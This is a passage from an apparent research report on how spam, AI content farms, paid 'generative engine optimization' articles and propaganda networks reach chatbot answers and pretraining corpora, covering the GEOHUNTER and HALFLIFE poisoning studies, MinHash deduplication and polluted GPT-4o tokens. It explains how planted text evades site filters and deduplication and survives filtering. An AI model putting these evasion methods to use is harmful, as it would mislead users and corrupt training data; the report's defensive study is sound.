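Llama's scores also fell after training on the control posts. With only the final round of instructions and no training on posts, it scored 77.2 on the science questions. Further training on almost anything can disturb a finished chatbot, so Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with random posts and with ordinary web pages from C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl.

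| Extra training text | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts with no interactions | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on junk lowered the reasoning score by 20 points, and training on ordinary web pages lowered it by 10.6, slightly more than random posts did. So about half of the fall after training on junk could come from the extra training itself. On long texts, web pages did little harm, but random posts did about three quarters as much damage as junk. Much of the loss on long texts therefore seems to come from training on tweets, whether or not they were popular.

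The size of the effect also depends on how strongly the training changes the model. When the team made each training step a tenth as large, the gap between junk and control on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. A larger model (70 billion parameters), this time answering the science questions without step-by-step reasoning, lost 5 points after training on junk. But the team reported no control for that model, so some of the loss may again come from the extra training.

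### Trying to repair the model

The team tried to undo the damage to Llama with more good training. They increased the final round from 5,000 instruction examples to 50,000, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. This restored performance on long texts much more than reasoning. At best, the gap to the original model shrank from 22.9 points to 9 on long texts and from 20 points to 17.3 on the science questions.

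Training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web pages helped less, which isn't surprising, since the same kind of text had lowered the reasoning score of an undamaged model. Asking the damaged model to criticise and correct its own answers made it less accurate. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the criticism instead, the damaged model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model after six rounds.

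Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage persists. Their tests support this for the remedies they tried, but comparing the repaired model with the original overstates how much of the lasting damage is due to junk. It would be fairer to give the control model the same repair and measure the remaining gap between the two.

### What this means for a filter based on likes

The experiment is evidence against treating likes as a sign of good training text, at least on Twitter. Models trained on popular posts of any length scored 54.1 on the science questions, compared with 66.8 for random posts and 70.7 for posts with no interactions. A filter that kept only popular posts would have done worse than choosing at random, as crawling by links did.

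The study by Xing and colleagues is weaker evidence about pretraining from scratch. Its models had already finished their training and then saw only posts until the final round of instructions. In a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens, the same posts would be mixed with books, code and web pages. The researchers call their work a pilot study and say other platforms may give different results.

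The experiment also provides no evidence about fraud, because the team counted interactions without checking whether anyone had bought them. The junk set may contain both earned and purchased popularity. Researchers could separate the two by comparing posts promoted by known sellers with posts that earned similar counts from real readers. If both harmed a model equally, the problem would lie in the kind of post that becomes popular, and removing fake likes would not fix it.

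Xing and colleagues suggest screening training text by its social engagement. If a corpus builder did this by removing short posts with more than 500 interactions, a company could keep out a short warning about its blenders by buying 500 likes for it. At the cheapest Facebook price from 2014, the likes would have cost less than $8.

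## AI-written content farms and sites aimed at chatbots

A content farm can buy a whole website that has already earned links and likes, instead of buying them in small packages. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), reporters for the technology magazine Futurism, describe one such company in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*. Brown Brothers Media buys publications known for subjects such as space travel, parenting or business news, then fills them with AI-generated articles. The reporters counted many thousands of new articles a month.

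The company began in the early 2020s with a small group of sites, several of which the brothers had founded. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that it bought more sites as it automated more of its writing. Its purchases range from established news sites to hobbyists' blogs. She also reports that it widely used invented writers and published fabricated reporting and first-hand accounts.

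In 2025 the company said its sites drew more than 50 million page views a month. Outsiders can't easily check this figure, and it doesn't show how many of the views went to AI-written articles. When Futurism started asking questions, the company began deleting large amounts of content.

### What the buyer of an old site gets

Selling a site changes who writes for it but not its links, age or place on lists of trusted sources. Common Crawl's harmonic centrality depends only on which domains link to a site. A farm that buys a well-linked news site therefore gets the score that the old editors took years to earn, along with the crawler's higher page limit for high-scoring domains. TrustRank has the same weakness because links that other people made before the sale still pass trust to the site.

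Private blog networks already exploit expired domains, which often keep the value of their old links, as Practical Ecommerce points out. A publication that is still running also gives a buyer readers, a familiar name and an archive of real articles, and it never goes offline between owners. The same thing happens with audiences on YouTube. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) studies established channels that change their subject completely, such as one known for cat memes that starts promoting cryptocurrency services.

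The archive can also hide the new articles from a filter that judges whole sites. Suppose that a filter accepts a site if the average quality of its pages is at least *t*. The archive has *M* articles with an average score of *q*(old), and the buyer's articles average *q*(new), which is below *t*. The site passes until the number of new articles exceeds

*M* × (*q*(old) − *t*) / (*t* − *q*(new))

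In a hypothetical case, a site has an archive of 20,000 articles that average 3.5 on a five-point scale, new articles average 1.5, and the threshold for the site's average is 3. The buyer can add about 6,700 articles before the average falls below the threshold. At 2,000 a month, that takes more than three months, and a corpus builder who crawled the site during that time would accept all the new articles in the crawl.

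Google's approach partly resembles this filter. Google says in its rules on site reputation that it generally assumes a page, even a new one, matches the overall quality of the other pages on its domain. It doesn't publish how much weight it gives this assumption, and its ranking systems work mainly on individual pages.

A corpus builder could get around the problem by scoring a site's recent pages separately from its archive. Old crawls would show when a site that had published ten articles a day started publishing a hundred. A jump like that would be a good reason to look at the new pages, though it wouldn't prove a sale, since the site might have merged with another or put its paper archive online.

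### What Google's rules cover

Google announced rules against three related practices in March 2024. Only one of them clearly fits a company that buys live publications:

| Rule | What it forbids | Does it fit a bought news site? |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domain abuse | Buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate rankings, with content of little value | Only if the old owner had let the domain expire |
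| Scaled content abuse | Generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings instead of helping users | Yes, if that was the main purpose |
| Site reputation abuse | Hosting other parties' content mainly to exploit the site's established ranking | Probably not, because the new owner publishes its own content |

The rule on expired domains was a response to cases like The Hairpin, a women-run website that stopped publishing in 2018. Search Engine Journal reports that a Serbian DJ bought the domain after it expired in 2023 and turned the site into an AI content farm. He kept some of the old articles but replaced their authors' names with the names of men who had no online presence. He told Wired he bought the domain for its authority and reputation. By March 2024 the site had disappeared from Google's results.

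Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) gives a similar example, in which someone fills a medical site's old domain with casino pages. But Google allows people to use an old domain for a new, original site meant to serve readers.

Google's rule on scaled content replaced an older one against automatically generated pages. Once light editing could disguise a language model's output, Google could no longer rely on how a page was made, so the new rule depends on the page's purpose. It also covers human writers, and could in principle apply to a company like Demand Media. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has never said how many pages are too many.

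A site that breaks the rule can lose its place in the search results, and Google's advertising policies also bar Google-served ads from pages that violate its spam rules. Rijo describes an earlier case, from 2023, in which the start-up Causal used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on topics taken from a competitor's site. A marketer involved boasted that the articles had brought 3.6 million visits. By mid-December, Causal was getting about 190,000 visits, down 69% from about 610,000 in early October.

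In May 2026, Google clarified that these rules also apply to AI-generated answers in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. In August, it released its third spam update of the year (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update*). *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes reports that the update mainly caught mass-produced AI pages.

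Like Panda, these penalties leave the pages on the web. A bought news site could disappear from Google's results and still have all the links that give it high priority in Common Crawl's crawls.

### How fast AI-written pages are growing

Web pages with advertising space send requests to advertising systems to fill it, so the number of requests from low-quality AI-generated pages, or "AI slop", is one measure of their growth. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that these requests rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, an average increase of 21% a month.

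The figures come from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. It also found more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while traffic to them quadrupled. Average traffic per site must have fallen by at least about a fifth, as one would expect if new sites are so cheap to create that even a small audience makes them profitable.

Ad requests are a poor guide to the amount of text, though, because one page can send several requests and a popular page sends them again for every visitor. Some of the increase could also come from DoubleVerify getting better at recognising these sites. The figures don't include the total number of requests from all websites, so they can't show what share of the web is slop.

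Estimates of how many new pages are AI-written depend heavily on what counts as AI-written. The marketing company Ahrefs examined 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025 and found some AI-generated text in 74% of them, but judged only 2.5% to be entirely AI-generated. Graphite, another marketing company, took 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed most of its text to AI. By that test, about half of those published in early 2025 were AI-generated.

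Graphite also measured its detector's errors. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If *f* is the share of human articles wrongly flagged and *m* is the share of AI articles missed, the true share of AI articles is

(share flagged − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

For a flagged share of 50%, this gives a true share of 48%, so the errors make little difference. They matter much more where AI text is rare. If the detector flagged 5% of the articles on a group of sites, the true share would be under 1%.

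The missed share is the less certain of the two figures, because Graphite tested unedited text from one model. If people edit their articles or use newer models, the detector may miss more. If it missed 20%, the true share would be about 60%. Both companies' samples also predate the growth that DoubleVerify measured in 2026.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't measure how much of the web is content farms, because a shop may use a language model to write accurate instructions for its own blenders, and a farm may still pay people to write. Neither company measured the share of AI-written pages that make a model worse when it trains on them, which would be more useful to someone building a corpus.

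### Articles for chatbots to read

Brown Brothers Media needs human visitors for its page views, but businesses that sell mentions in chatbots' answers need hardly any. The trade calls this service generative engine optimization (GEO). A company pays a GEO seller to publish articles that recommend its product, hoping chatbots will find them when someone asks what to buy.

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such operation in China. They searched three platforms where anyone can publish articles: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts text; Baijiahao, owned by the search company Baidu; and 360kuai, owned by Baidu's competitor Qihoo 360.

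They started by ordering two articles from a GEO seller to promote a company they had invented. The two accounts that published these articles were the only ones they knew for certain had taken payment. They collected the accounts' other articles, had a language model pick out likely clients' names from the titles, and searched the platforms for more accounts whose titles contained those names. They accepted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one of three signs:

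- it promoted several clients;
- it used the same titles as another account for the same client;
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that did so.

The team took new names to search for from the accepted accounts, and stopped searching a platform when few of the accounts it found there were new.

This method found 3,755 accounts. The team collected articles from about half of them and excluded genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that it classed as paid promotion. The team estimated that its search had found about 66% of the accounts it could have reached by searching for names on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai.

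The account total is more reliable than the article total. A person checked 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing the three signs, and agreed with 92% of the accounts the rule had accepted. The rule had also found 92% of the accounts that the person judged to belong. For articles, the team had to rely mostly on wording and format, because only 11% of the titles named a known client. A person agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample of 153 articles, but the agreement score was only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

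Most of the clients sold ordinary things such as skincare, liver supplements and exam courses. Ranked lists grew from 16% of the network's promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. One title pattern, a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. The lists' titles closely match what a buyer might ask a chatbot and often include the year to look recent.

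The network's median Bilibili account had nine followers, and a filter requiring 50 would have removed 63% of its accounts there. A popularity signal would have helped in this case, but only because the sellers had no reason to buy followers. The same filter would have removed a much smaller share of accounts on Baijiahao, where the median account had thousands of followers.

### What reached the answers

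Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants that search the web nine shopping questions based on the network's titles, then traced the pages the assistants cited. They counted the cited pages in three ways because the network's articles also appeared on sites the team had not searched. The narrowest count includes only pages by known network accounts, the next adds likely copies of their articles, and the broadest adds any page that names the client, including honest coverage.

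With a separate set of 14 questions, they measured how often the answers named the network's client and how often they named a leading brand that was not a client. The table shows five of the assistants:

| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | With copies | With any page naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
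| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |
| All tested | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% | 52% | 68% |

The network clearly reached Wenxin, mostly through Baidu's own platform, Baijiahao. Of the network's accounts that had promoted the relevant clients, 21% of those on Baijiahao appeared among the cited pages, compared with 1% of those on Bilibili. The evidence that the network reached ChatGPT is much weaker, because all the pages that connect the two merely name a client.

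It is harder to tell whether the articles changed the answers. The client appeared in 59% of answers when at least one cited page named it and in 15% when none did, but a well-known brand would appear more often in both pages and answers anyway. A comparison with similar small brands that had bought no articles would be more informative than one with leading brands. Clients that published more were no more likely to appear. The client appeared in at least 79% of answers in five product categories and at most 17% in four others. Tang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

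Individual claims are easier to trace. The network had published 1,185 articles about one client, a bicycle brand, and many of them ranked it as the "king" above four "queens". Wenxin repeated this invented-sounding hierarchy in two of three answers, and Gemini repeated it from one of the network's Bilibili articles. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, named a different brand as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The network also published articles defending a stock-advice company, but the assistants still mentioned in 19 of 25 answers that a regulator had penalised it.

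The sellers adapted when they attracted attention. In March 2026 a national television programme in China used ranked lists to show how a GEO service had got assistants to recommend a product that didn't exist. By September, the share of the network's promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts with rankings in their titles had fallen from 50% to 18%, while titles phrased as buyers' questions had become more common. The bicycle campaign kept its rankings until September and then dropped most of them within days. Some of its new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, then gave the brand's "real" position. A filter trained to recognise the old lists would have missed these new articles.

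### The Pravda network

Some political publishers may be doing the same thing. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram posts in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the sites published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites had few human visitors, the nonprofit suggested that they were meant for the crawlers that collect text for language models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

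In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some prompts were deliberately leading, and NewsGuard had chosen claims the network was known to promote, so an ordinary user would not see the same rate.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the idea of grooming. In their smaller test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited the network. Most of the citations appeared in answers to questions on which reliable sources had published little. They concluded that the network had not manipulated the models, and that chatbots cite these sites because of gaps in the available information, known as data voids.

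These explanations are compatible. A publisher can create a data void by making up a story, since no reliable outlet will have written about something that never happened. The only pages about the product on Chinese television, for example, were planted to promote it. But the data-void explanation suggests that volume matters less than the American Sunlight Project feared. Another thousand articles from Pravda may have little effect on a subject that thousands of reliable articles already cover, while a single page may be enough where there is nothing else.

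Neither test can show that the articles had entered a model's training data. A chatbot that links to a Pravda page probably found it with a search. One that repeats a claim without a link might have learned it in training or found it in a search result that it didn't cite.

### Search results and training data

A page can influence a chatbot through web search or through training. If the chatbot searches the web before answering, the page only has to be among the results it reads. To influence the underlying model, the page has to be in a crawl, get through the filters and deduplication, and then change what the model learns.

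Timing often shows whether a chatbot found an article through search or learned its contents in training. The assistants in the television programme recommended the nonexistent product within days of the articles' appearing, too soon for a new model to have been trained on them. When a farm deletes a page, search engines eventually drop it and chatbots stop finding it, but if Common Crawl has already fetched the page, it stays in the archive and can enter future corpora. Brown Brothers Media's deletions therefore don't remove its articles from any crawl that already contains them.

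*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 popular searches run over 40 days. The domains that AI Overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, but 29.8% of them did not appear on that page. Google therefore selects sources for its AI answers differently, and a page can be cited without ranking highly in ordinary results. This selection does not protect training corpora, which have their own filters.

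The invented company from the GEOHUNTER study would be a good way to test whether planted articles reach a model's training data. Its only coverage before the study was the two articles that the team had ordered. If a later model could describe the company with web search turned off, those articles, or something that repeated them, must have entered its training data. For the test to work, the team would have to keep the company's name out of its own publications. So far the team has tested only assistants with search turned on, so its results are evidence only about retrieval. Separate experiments test how often planted text survives the filters, using pages whose wording the researchers know.

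### Finding groups instead of single texts

Language models have made it harder to detect a content farm from a single article. A program can write a thousand versions of the same advertisement, each fluent and different enough to escape deduplication. Google's researchers have responded by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike.

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system for detecting groups of accounts that post mass-produced content on video platforms. One part looks for accounts that the same person or program probably controls, using data such as how they connect to the platform and when they upload. Another part scores their content for signs of mass production, such as scripts built from the same template. The system acts on groups that score highly on both. A language model rates the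 channels, and people review those it rates with low confidence.

The paper's results vary by the type of content and the decision:

| Content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Violates the rules | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by synthetic voices | Acceptable | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Violates the rules | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content | Acceptable | 88% | 95% |
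| Shocking or gory content | Acceptable | 72% | 95% |

When the system flagged a channel for breaking the rules, it was right 95% of the time, but it missed almost a third of the violations involving sexual content. It was much less reliable at clearing channels for shocking content, where 28% of those it approved should not have passed. These figures are for the language model that rates content, so they don't show how much the grouping added.

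Google's summaries of the work differ on its overall effect. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report that over six months the system removed 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels and saved about 83 hours of human review. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe a test on 16,250 channels a week, with a false alarm rate below 0.05%, and estimate that it saved over 1,100 hours a week. If the first paper's counts are right, the average group had 2.6 channels, far fewer than the 188 accounts that promoted one bicycle brand in China.

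*The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes a related Google system in which several AI agents investigate a suspicious group of channels. One agent examines the links between the channels, another their behaviour and a third their content, and a fourth weighs the findings. The behaviour agent might report that every channel used the same version of an operating system and uploaded within the same five seconds. The paper lists measures for judging the system but gives no results for them.

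Corpus builders don't have the private connection data that Google uses, but GEOHUNTER found some strong patterns using only public titles, dates and account names. For example, when a Bilibili article reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, about half of the copies came within an hour. Crawls of the open web also contain titles and often publication dates, so a corpus builder could search them for groups of sites that repeatedly publish about the same obscure product on the same day. No one seems to have tried this on a pretraining corpus.

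Ordinary publishing would cause false alarms. Newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency print the same story under the same headline within minutes of each other, and companies send one press release to hundreds of outlets. Tang and colleagues had to set aside 51 genuine news outlets that their rule had accepted. A builder would need to do something similar and could start with a list of established news sites. The list would have to be checked for recent changes of ownership, or it would protect the titles that Brown Brothers Media has bought.

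## Copied, templated and planted text inside training corpora

An article from a content farm, or from a network like Pravda, must pass a corpus builder's filters before a model can learn from it. The survival rate is the share of such text that remains after a filtering stage. Much of the text is removed by rules that delete pages that look like junk and by deduplication, which deletes copies, regardless of popularity.

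### Rules against spam and boilerplate

Some rules remove boilerplate line by line. C4, built from a single crawl in 2019, keeps only lines that end in a full stop or similar punctuation and drops short lines, which removes most menus and buttons. The filter for RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon language models, uses a list of unwanted lines instead. It treats social media counters such as "3 likes" as boilerplate and deletes them along with navigation buttons and calls to action (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, 2023). If these deletions remove more than 5% of a page, the filter discards the whole page.

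Other rules remove whole pages of spam. C4 excludes any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". RefinedWeb's pipeline blocks 4.6 million domains, including fraudulent and adult sites, before processing any text. It then applies limits on repetition, length and symbols like those described earlier. Penedo and colleagues aimed these rules at machine-generated spam, which they describe as mostly keyword lists, boilerplate and strings of special characters.

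ROOTS, a multilingual corpus built for the BLOOM model, takes web text from OSCAR, a cleaned version of Common Crawl. The builders of ROOTS added further rules and their own deduplication, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues note in *The FineWeb Datasets*.

FineWeb combines many of these rules. Hugging Face found that C4's punctuation rule improved sentence completion more than any of C4's other rules, but used a milder version. This version removes a page only if about 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Many of the removed pages were short lists or contained only layout text such as "Home" and "Sign up".

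RefinedWeb's filtering rules improved scores on most, but not all, of the corpora tested. A one-billion-parameter model trained on barely filtered text scored 52.7% on a set of six tasks. Applying the rules raised this to 54.3%, and deduplication raised it to 56.2%. When Penedo and colleagues applied the same rules to four other corpora, scores rose by 0.4 to 0.8 points on three and fell by 0.4 on the fourth. Deduplication raised scores on all four, by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

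### A small MinHash example

MinHash, the method for finding near copies, can be shown with two one-sentence pages:

- Sales tax in Ohio is charged on most goods
- Sales tax in Utah is charged on most goods

FineWeb and RefinedWeb compare runs of five words, but this example uses runs of two to keep it short. Suppose two pages have eight different runs each, and six of those runs occur on both pages. There are ten different runs in total, so the similarity is 6/10.

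The program gives each run a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. It keeps only the smallest number on each page. Two different numberings might look like this:

| Run | Page | First numbering | Second numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| sales tax | Both | 62 | 35 |
| tax in | Both | 48 | 71 |
| in Ohio | Ohio | 77 | 9 |
| Ohio is | Ohio | 31 | 58 |
| in Utah | Utah | 85 | 44 |
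| Utah is | Utah | 90 | 27 |
| is charged | Both | 14 | 66 |
| charged on | Both | 53 | 80 |
| on most | Both | 29 | 19 |
| most goods | Both | 70 | 92 |

In the first numbering, the smallest number, 14, belongs to a run on both pages, so their minimums match. In the second, the minimum is 9 on the Ohio page and 19 on the Utah page, so they differ. Each of the ten runs is equally likely to have the smallest number, and six of the ten are on both pages. The minimums therefore match 60% of the time, which equals the pages' similarity.

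FineWeb uses 112 numberings in 14 groups of eight. The formula given earlier implies that it would flag this pair 21% of the time. RefinedWeb uses 9,000 numberings, which gives a sharper cut-off. It flags 30% of pairs with a similarity of 0.7 and 99.5% of those with a similarity of 0.8, while FineWeb flags 56% and 92%.

These RefinedWeb figures assume 450 groups of 20 numbers, as Hugging Face describes the setting. The RefinedWeb paper gives 20 groups of 450, probably by mistake, because with 450 numbers to match in each group, the program would miss about 80% of pairs with a similarity of 0.99.

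### Why removing more copies left worse text

Hugging Face first assumed that more deduplication would always produce better text. It compared all 96 crawls with one another, starting with the newest, and deleted anything that matched a page it had already kept. This cut the dataset from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion, and the oldest crawls lost as much as 90% of their text. But a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained on the data before deduplication.

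In the test on the 2013 crawl described earlier, the deleted text trained a better model than the surviving text. The researchers read samples of both and found more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the surviving text, which may explain the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 96 crawls contains the same 90 lasting pages, plus 10 new junk pages that disappear before the next crawl. Junk makes up 10% of each crawl. Deduplicating across all the crawls keeps only the newest copy of each lasting page but all 960 junk pages. Junk then makes up 91% of the dataset, and all of what remains from the older crawls.

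Real crawls overlap much less, but the effect is in the same direction. The crawler often fetches the same page again, so a match in a later crawl may show only that the page stayed online, not that anyone copied it. Either way, good pages seem more likely to have a match than junk pages.

Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. The team then tried several lighter ways to remove copies across crawls, but all of them made the model worse. The team suspects that most of the benefit comes from deleting huge groups of copies, with hundreds of thousands of pages each, and that deleting groups of fewer than about 100 pages hurts performance.

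Hugging Face compared the worse text from the failed attempt with the better text and found 17 possible new rules. It kept the three that helped most, which remove pages with little punctuation, many repeated lines or many short lines.

*Olmo 3* treats the number of copies of a document as a weak sign of quality. Publishers can fake this popularity signal too. The Pravda network, for example, could give an article a high count by publishing it on all of its roughly 150 sites.

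### Aggregators whose copies differ slightly

To people, the tax-rate pages described earlier are obviously copies, but MinHash can treat them as unique.

Suppose an aggregator has many thousands of 204-word pages made from one template. Each page has 200 runs of five consecutive words. Each figure or name that changes from page to page alters five of these runs, provided the changes are far enough apart. Let *f* be the share of a page's runs that come from the template and are therefore the same on every page.

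Two of these pages can match in a group of eight numbers only if all eight come from the template on both pages. For any one page, the chance of this is *f*⁸. A page that has no such group among its 14 matches nothing and stays in the corpus. If no figure or name occurs on two pages, the share of pages that survive is

(1 − *f*⁸)¹⁴

| Words that change | Template's share of runs | Chance that two given pages match | Pages that survive |
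|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 87% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 75% | 21% | 23% |
| 15 | 62.5% | 2.5% | 72% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.2% | 95% |

With ten changes, only 21% of pairs match, but the program removes 77% of the pages. It puts two pages in the same group as a third if both match it, even if they don't match each other, and keeps one page from each group. With 20 changes, or about one word in ten, the program keeps nearly all the pages.

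Using 9,000 hash functions, as RefinedWeb does, hardly helps, since 24% of pages with ten changes would still survive. Penedo and colleagues also delete any passage of more than 50 tokens that is repeated word for word elsewhere. This removes licences and long notices, but it misses a template with a new figure every ten words, because no repeated passage in it is that long.

Comparing pages across crawls would therefore tend to favour aggregators, because their pages would count as unique while ordinary pages that stay online would be reduced to one copy each. An aggregator that copies a page exactly can also replace the original, since Hugging Face keeps one page at random from each group of duplicates. If ten sites copied the bicycle hobbyist's guide, the hobbyist's own page would have a one in eleven chance of being kept.

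### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI keeps its training corpora private, but it publishes the list of tokens its models use. A program builds this list by repeatedly joining the two neighbouring pieces of text that occur together most often. A long phrase can become a single token only if it was common in the text the program read.

In May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the Princeton doctoral student Tianle Cai listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common in everyday conversation. Nearly all the rest were phrases from gambling or pornography sites. The longest tokens in the previous vocabulary were ordinary terms such as "life cycles".

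Some of this spam was on respectable websites. Google had indexed a search page on the US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese pornography site. The pornography site's name appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. Blocking known spam domains would not have removed that page.

A list of the longest tokens exaggerates the problem, though, because spammers repeat themselves a lot and use long phrases, as a reader commented under Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024). The post puts such phrases at 90% of the language used to train the model, which mistakes their share of the longest tokens for their share of the text.

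For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled all of the more than 1,600 Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary with at least three characters. They judged 773 (46.6%) to be polluted, including 459 about gambling and 219 about sex. Their broad definition also covered phrases such as "watch online". The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a vocabulary with only 17 polluted tokens (0.17%), so a developer can evidently avoid most of them.

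### Whether the spam reached the model

A polluted vocabulary doesn't prove that the model trained on spam, because developers often build the vocabulary early and filter the training text later. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told MIT Technology Review that this order can leave a model with tokens that hardly ever appeared in its training text.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to repeat tokens, and it repeated 96% of normal ones but only 54% of polluted ones. A model trained on the polluted phrases thousands of times should be able to copy them, so this result suggests that GPT-4o was not. But the team also found that the model tended to respond to one polluted token with others. They think it learned these associations in pretraining and that later training did not include the phrases. Another possible explanation is that the model never learned to tell the tokens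 apart.

The team also tried to estimate the amount of spam from the order of the tokens. Common tokens join the vocabulary early and get low numbers. Using corpora whose contents are public, they fitted a curve of the form

frequency = *a* × (token number)ᵇ

where *b* is negative. They tested it on mC4, a multilingual version of C4. The curve implied that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while a direct count gave 2.14%. It was therefore too high by almost half, but of the right order. It did worse at dividing the total between gambling, pornography and other topics.

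For GPT-4o, they used one token, the name of a pornographic film actress. From its number in the vocabulary, 185,946, they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. To check this, they mixed such pages into *The Pile* at that rate and built a new vocabulary, in which the name was number 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's. The estimate can at most describe the text used to build GPT-4o's vocabulary, and OpenAI has not published the data that would confirm it.

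The paper claims that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", but this ratio seems to reflect length more than frequency. The formula multiplies frequency by length, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. Their token numbers are nearly the same, so by the team's own method they should be about equally common.

One news page in mC4 contained a gambling phrase 67 times, concentrated at the beginning and end, with mostly normal content in between. A filter that accepts or rejects whole pages has to either keep the spam or throw away the article.

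### Measuring the survival of planted comments

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, follows comments that an attacker adds to other people's pages through each stage of this process. The researchers call their method HALFLIFE. They searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in stored copies of the pages with their own text, then ran the edited copies through the filters used for Olmo 3.

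| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the general rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The 47.1% mentioned earlier covers only the last of these stages. The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, and about 0.13% of all crawled pages would end up in the corpus with a planted comment. Deduplication made no difference because it compared whole pages, so it could not catch a short comment on an otherwise unique page.

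The filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with planted text, but they also rejected 92.8% of the pages that still had their original comments, so they were hardly detecting the planted text.

The team points out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.13% is a share of the crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus. Reaching 0.13% would also require an attacker to post successfully on every page with comments. Many sites require a login or have moderators, and the team did not try to post on any real site.

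Common Crawl stores pages before the advertising code runs, so its archive doesn't contain the text of automatically placed advertisements. A company can't get its text into a corpus like this one just by buying them.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a separate test, about two thirds of planted claims survived such rewriting, while strings of nonsense did not.

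*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that filters generally judge a document by its form and do not check whether it is correct.

### What planted text did to models of different sizes

To measure the effect on models, the researchers added text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, to web text. They used three pairs of companies and trained models of five sizes with different amounts of the added text. They tested how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text did this between 51% and 57% of the time.

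The table shows how many points the planted text added, before and after the models learned to follow instructions. Each dose is the planted text's share of all the training text.

| Parameters | Before, 0.001% dose | Before, 0.1% dose | After, 0.001% dose | After, 0.1% dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
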